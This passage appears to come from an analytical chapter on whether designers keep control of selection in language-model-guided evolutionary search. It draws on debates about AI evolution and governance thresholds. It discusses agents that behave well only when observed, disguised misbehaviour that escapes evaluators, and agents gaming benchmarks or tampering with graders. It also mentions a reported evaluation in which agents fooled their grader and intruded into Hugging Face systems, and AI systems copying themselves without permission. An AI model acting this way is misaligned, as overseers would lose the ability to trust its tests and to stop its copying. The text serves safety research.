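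SAGA also differs from the others in when the outside measure is applied. A bad reward function in Eureka wastes one training run, because *F* then rejects it. A bad scoring function in SAGA can misdirect a whole inner search, and during an autopilot run the only check is the analyser, which is another model. Du and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA needs objectives that a computer can verify. For problems without such objectives, they propose adding human judgements or automated experiments to the loop.

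## Whether the designer loses control of fitness

In an autopilot run of SAGA, models write the scoring code and review the results, so people no longer set most of the criterion. Designers can also lose control in other ways, and four questions help to distinguish them: who writes the selection criterion, whether the evaluator applies it as the writer intended, how far the variation operator steers the population, and whether the designer can still change the criterion or stop the copying. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI development as a whole is slipping out of human control. Most of their arguments concern AI systems that spread through the world, and only some of those arguments apply to programs in an archive.

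### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder setting, where people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

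Promptbreeder is an example of breeding, since people supply the labelled questions and fixed code does the copying. The example for the ecosystem setting is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how self-replicating programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time, although nobody had written a fitness function. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the computationally demanding copying steps and used those of their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the old ones. Cooperative programs appeared later, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

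Müller and colleagues expect generative models to speed up evolution in either setting. A language model can draw on large libraries of public code and reason about which new functions would help a system survive or replicate. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria that take resistance genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation.

A foundation model used as a mutation operator guides variation, but the goal depends on the setting. In a breeder setting, the model proposes variants it predicts will score well on the designer's evaluator. In an ecosystem, it would propose variants it predicts will spread. A better operator therefore makes either kind of selection more effective, but this is good for the designer only in the breeder setting.

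### Hendrycks's argument that fitness drifts

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the criteria people write may not determine which AI systems become common. He defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, whether through copying, imitation or wider use. Under this definition, an evaluator's score is only one influence on fitness.

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents can meet all three, because developers adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones and copy rivals' successful designs. He then lists traits that help an agent spread, which include being useful but also merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off and gaining resources.

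Hendrycks gives two reasons why developers may fail to select against the harmful traits. First, companies under competitive pressure select what keeps them competitive, even when they would prefer something safer. Second, an agent that behaves well under observation and badly elsewhere would pass developers' tests and survive selection, just as Volkswagen passed emissions tests with software that made its cars run cleanly only during the test.

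A small advantage is enough to produce drift. Suppose 99 of every 100 agents come from a careful developer, and the other comes from a rival whose agents break rules when nobody is likely to notice. If the rival's agents spread 10% faster in each round, they outnumber the careful ones after 49 rounds. The careful developer's criterion hasn't changed, but it now governs less than half of the population. At the extreme, Hendrycks expects "fitness convergence", in which agents that value anything besides their own spread lose out to those that don't.

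Hendrycks presents his detailed scenario as speculative and accepts that selection would be weak if AI systems adapted slowly, differed little or faced little competition. Programs inside a FunSearch run face little outside selection pressure, because the designer's code alone decides which ones are copied. His argument applies better after the search, when users choose which evolved programs to adopt. Google kept control of this step when it introduced AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in its own data centres.

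### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), answer Hendrycks with a comparison to domestic animals. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing, so selection favoured meekness. They argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. In their view, people direct the evolution of technology by designing variants and, more importantly, by selecting among them.

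Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, and an animal that escapes and breeds freely has become feral. AI systems still count as domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release or withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that competition need not favour dangerous products. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and those that neglect it face penalties under regulation and liability law.

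Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication does not guarantee safety, since an army could deliberately select the most lethal weapons. Breeders also don't need to understand what changes inside the organism. Some who knew nothing of molecular genetics sometimes produced poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again. In evolutionary search, their test for domestication covers who selects and whether people can stop the copying, but not whether the evaluator measures what the designer meant. For example, the cache programs that kept every token were fully domesticated, yet they scored well without doing what the designer intended.

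Boudry and Friederich also doubt that evolution would be blind among AI systems that plan their own improvement, because these systems would choose their changes with foresight. That may be a good objection to Hendrycks's prediction that evolution will make AI systems selfish, but the designer would still lose control of fitness. A system that chose its own successors would control both the fitness criterion and any changes to it.

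### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry applied the domestication argument to the *PNAS* paper in a letter to the journal and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, and he considers their division into breeders and ecosystems close to his own. But he thinks they overstate how near the danger is.

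Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, hold that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. They say that as systems become more complex, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", with testers judging a system by what it does because they cannot read its behaviour from its internal workings. Such tests easily miss rare failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but ten million uses would produce about 100 disasters. A breeder relying on those tests would almost always rate this agent the same as a perfectly safe one, so selection could not remove the fault.

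This objection is about how well the evaluator applies the criterion, so it is directly relevant to evolutionary search. It is weaker where designers can check more than behaviour. For example, AlphaEvolve's matrix methods passed an exact check, and people can read a short packing rule line by line. A coding agent with many tools is much harder to check this way.

Müller and colleagues also question the comparison with domesticated animals. Their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains in the release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or get around restrictions. The institute adds that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade that control,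 as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

How far this applies depends on what the search is evolving. Selecting packing rules that use fewer bins doesn't make them better at copying themselves, and unlike bacteria that survive an antibiotic, they stop multiplying when the search loop stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the case that worries Müller and colleagues because it selects for programming skill, which an agent could also use to tamper with its evaluator or leave its test environment.

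#### Punishing misbehaviour that testers can see

Stricter control can also backfire. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people restrict AI systems they judge to be self-serving. When those judgements are imperfect, selection favours real compliance only if the penalty falls within a certain range. A weak penalty leaves misbehaviour advantageous, and a very strong one can make disguise or evasion more advantageous than compliance.

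An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each strategy reduces growth by some amount, and the evaluator penalises a system by *P* whenever it flags that system.

| Strategy | Own cost | Chance of a flag | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 5% | 2 + 0.05*P* |
| Misbehave openly | 0 | 60% | 0.6*P* |
| Misbehave in disguise | 3 | 1% | 3 + 0.01*P* |

Complying loses the least fitness only when *P* is between about 3.6 and 25. Above 25, disguise loses the least, because it avoids enough penalties to make up for its larger initial loss. A designer who found disguised agents in an archive would therefore do better to improve the evaluator than to increase the penalty, which would make the problem worse.

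Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Roughly 700 of these agents also helped to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation tested agents and did not run an evolutionary search, so it is evidence about what capable agents may do to an evaluator, not about what selection produces. A search that copied the agents with the highest grades could have spread the tampering.

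In Lo and Zhao's model, good behaviour that people established through restrictions also erodes after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it. A designer's criterion would then matter only while someone applied it.

#### How near the ecosystem is

On timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say these abilities did not come from evolution but could allow a move to the ecosystem setting. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm.

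The experiments support the claim that copying can happen without a breeder. An ecosystem would also need the copies to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many rounds, which these experiments alone do not show. The precautionary argument is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, so it does not settle whether Boudry is right about the present.

### Thresholds for evolvability

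A regulator could do little with the word "ecosystem" unless there were a way to recognise one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to *PNAS*, propose that developers assess five properties of a system:

- whether it can create copies or new instances by itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
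- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or merging parts of itself;
- whether something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or success at evasion;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud services, robots or other parts of the outside world.

FunSearch has three of these properties, since its programs persist, change and compete for high scores, but they cannot copy themselves or act outside the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gives its agents a tool for running commands, although fixed code still determines which agent reproduces. Evolutionary searches therefore normally have several of the properties, and whether a system combines independent copying with outside access matters more than how many properties it has.

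Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of every change to prompts, memories, tools, added weights and reward models. In an evolutionary search, such records would supply the parentage needed for the Price equation and help a designer find and remove the descendants of a candidate that had exploited the evaluator.

The letter links release to explicit limits, including that agents cannot deploy themselves unsupervised or acquire cloud computing independently, and that developers can revoke variants. Developers would also have to run agents in isolated environments and test in advance that they can shut the agents down. Most of these conditions are yes-or-no, and the letter sets no passing standard for the shutdown test, so "measurable thresholds" slightly overstates them. Still, an auditor could check them, which the breeder and ecosystem labels do not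 allow. The conditions mainly protect the ability to stop the copying and would not reveal whether a benchmark rewards the wrong thing.

### What guided variation does to control

#### The case that it strengthens control

A designer of classical genetic programming can influence mutation only through mutation rates and the choice of building blocks. With a language model, the designer can write instructions such as "keep the capacity check" or "try rules that take the previous item into account". The model learned from human text, so it can interpret these words, to some extent, as people usually mean them. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) emphasises that a text-based operator needs no special design for each problem and should improve as language models do.

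A designer can also use guidance to steer a search without changing the score. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* writes new candidates with a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. It trains the model to associate good solutions with chosen traits, so that the model can generate offspring with those traits on request while the objective function stays the same. In the packing example, a designer could ask for short rules and leave the evaluator to count bins. Adding a length penalty to the score would be riskier, because the search might then accept a wasteful rule for being short.

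Operators vary greatly in how well they follow instructions. Siper and colleagues' model closely followed requests for weak or strong mutations only after special training. A model can also break a limit set in its instructions, as one did in Poudel and colleagues' cache search, so such a limit is safer in code that rejects forbidden edits.

#### The case that control passes to others

The designer does not choose most of what the operator has learned. *Instrumental succession* (2026) explains that the words, combinations and orderings people use often are common in the training data and so become part of the model. The model is likely to generate a packing rule often if many programmers have published it, whatever the designer's criterion favours. Later training by the model's developer adds further tendencies, which users may be unable to inspect.

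Designers can at least choose among models. *Language Model Crossover* notes that switching to another hosted model often takes changing only one line of code. A project summary from IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics research, says users of its version of FunSearch edit a small piece of Python and pick a model from one of many outside providers. This choice can have large effects, since some models in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment wrote far more varied programs than others. But if a provider replaced or withdrew a hosted model, the operator would change without the designer deciding to change it.

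Habits like these can outweigh selection when offspring replace their parents, as in the earlier example of transmission bias. When code scores the programs and an archive keeps the best ones, the model's developer affects which programs arise but cannot make the search prefer one that scores badly. The developer has much more influence when a model also judges the candidates, because its training then shapes both what the search proposes and what it keeps.

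Plain-language instructions give the designer finer control over individual changes, but the model's training limits the range of changes that instructions reliably produce. For a familiar problem such as bin packing, designers probably gain more control than they lose. The balance is less favourable when people have rarely written about the best solution.

### Delegation, revision and selection that nobody sets

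People who argue about control often conflate three situations. In the mildest, the designer delegates a judgement, for example by asking a language model to grade bin-packing rules for readability. The designer no longer decides each case, but can read the grades, reword the request or go back to scoring rules by how many bins they use.

Losing the power to revise a criterion is more serious, and it can happen without any delegation. A designer might score packing rules with ordinary code that counts bins, send the winning rule to 1,000 warehouses, and then discover that it crushes fragile items. If the warehouses run their own copies, correcting the evaluator will not recall the rule. Hendrycks similarly argues that once people depend on AI agents, it may be too late to select against the agents' faults.

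Selection can also happen without anyone setting the standard. If each warehouse copies the rule of whichever neighbour seems to be doing well, some rules will spread. Tierra worked this way inside the computer, but Ray could have changed its rules or switched it off, which nobody can do to an open market. Müller and colleagues fear an ecosystem in which nobody sets the selection and nobody can intervene.

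In current searches with foundation models, delegation is common and the other two situations are rare. SAGA delegates the writing of objectives, and in one experiment Hyperagents delegated the rule for choosing parents, but people could still end the run and change the setup. Promptbreeder delegates the mutation method as well. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Generative AI* calls this "self-referential self-improvement".

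The table applies the four questions to the main kinds of search, assuming the designer runs the search in a closed environment and can read its records.

| Kind of search | Who writes the criterion? | Does the evaluator apply it as intended? | How far does the operator steer? | Can the designer revise or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search with coded evaluators (FunSearch, AlphaEvolve) | The designer, as code | Consistently, but programs can exploit missing checks or inexact scores | The model's habits affect which programs arise, and code decides which to favour | Yes, by editing the code and rescoring the archive |
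| Prompt search (Promptbreeder, GEPA) | The designer, through labelled questions and sometimes written feedback | Consistently on those questions, though small sets reward luck and narrow rules | Strongly, since a model writes the prompts and sometimes the mutation instructions | Yes, by changing the questions and testing the prompts again |
| Model-judged search (QDAIF, OMNI) | The designer in words, which a model interprets | Often well on ordinary candidates, less reliably on those that score highest | Strongly, and the judge may share the tastes of the model that writes | Yes, by rewording the request or replacing the judge, but faults are harder to notice |
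| Self-editing agents (Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents) | The designer, through benchmarks, though agents can sometimes edit how scores determine parents | Benchmarks give consistent scores, but agents may learn to game them | Most strongly, because agents rewrite the procedure that produces their successors | Yes, while fixed code outside the agents controls copying and they cannot edit the evaluator |
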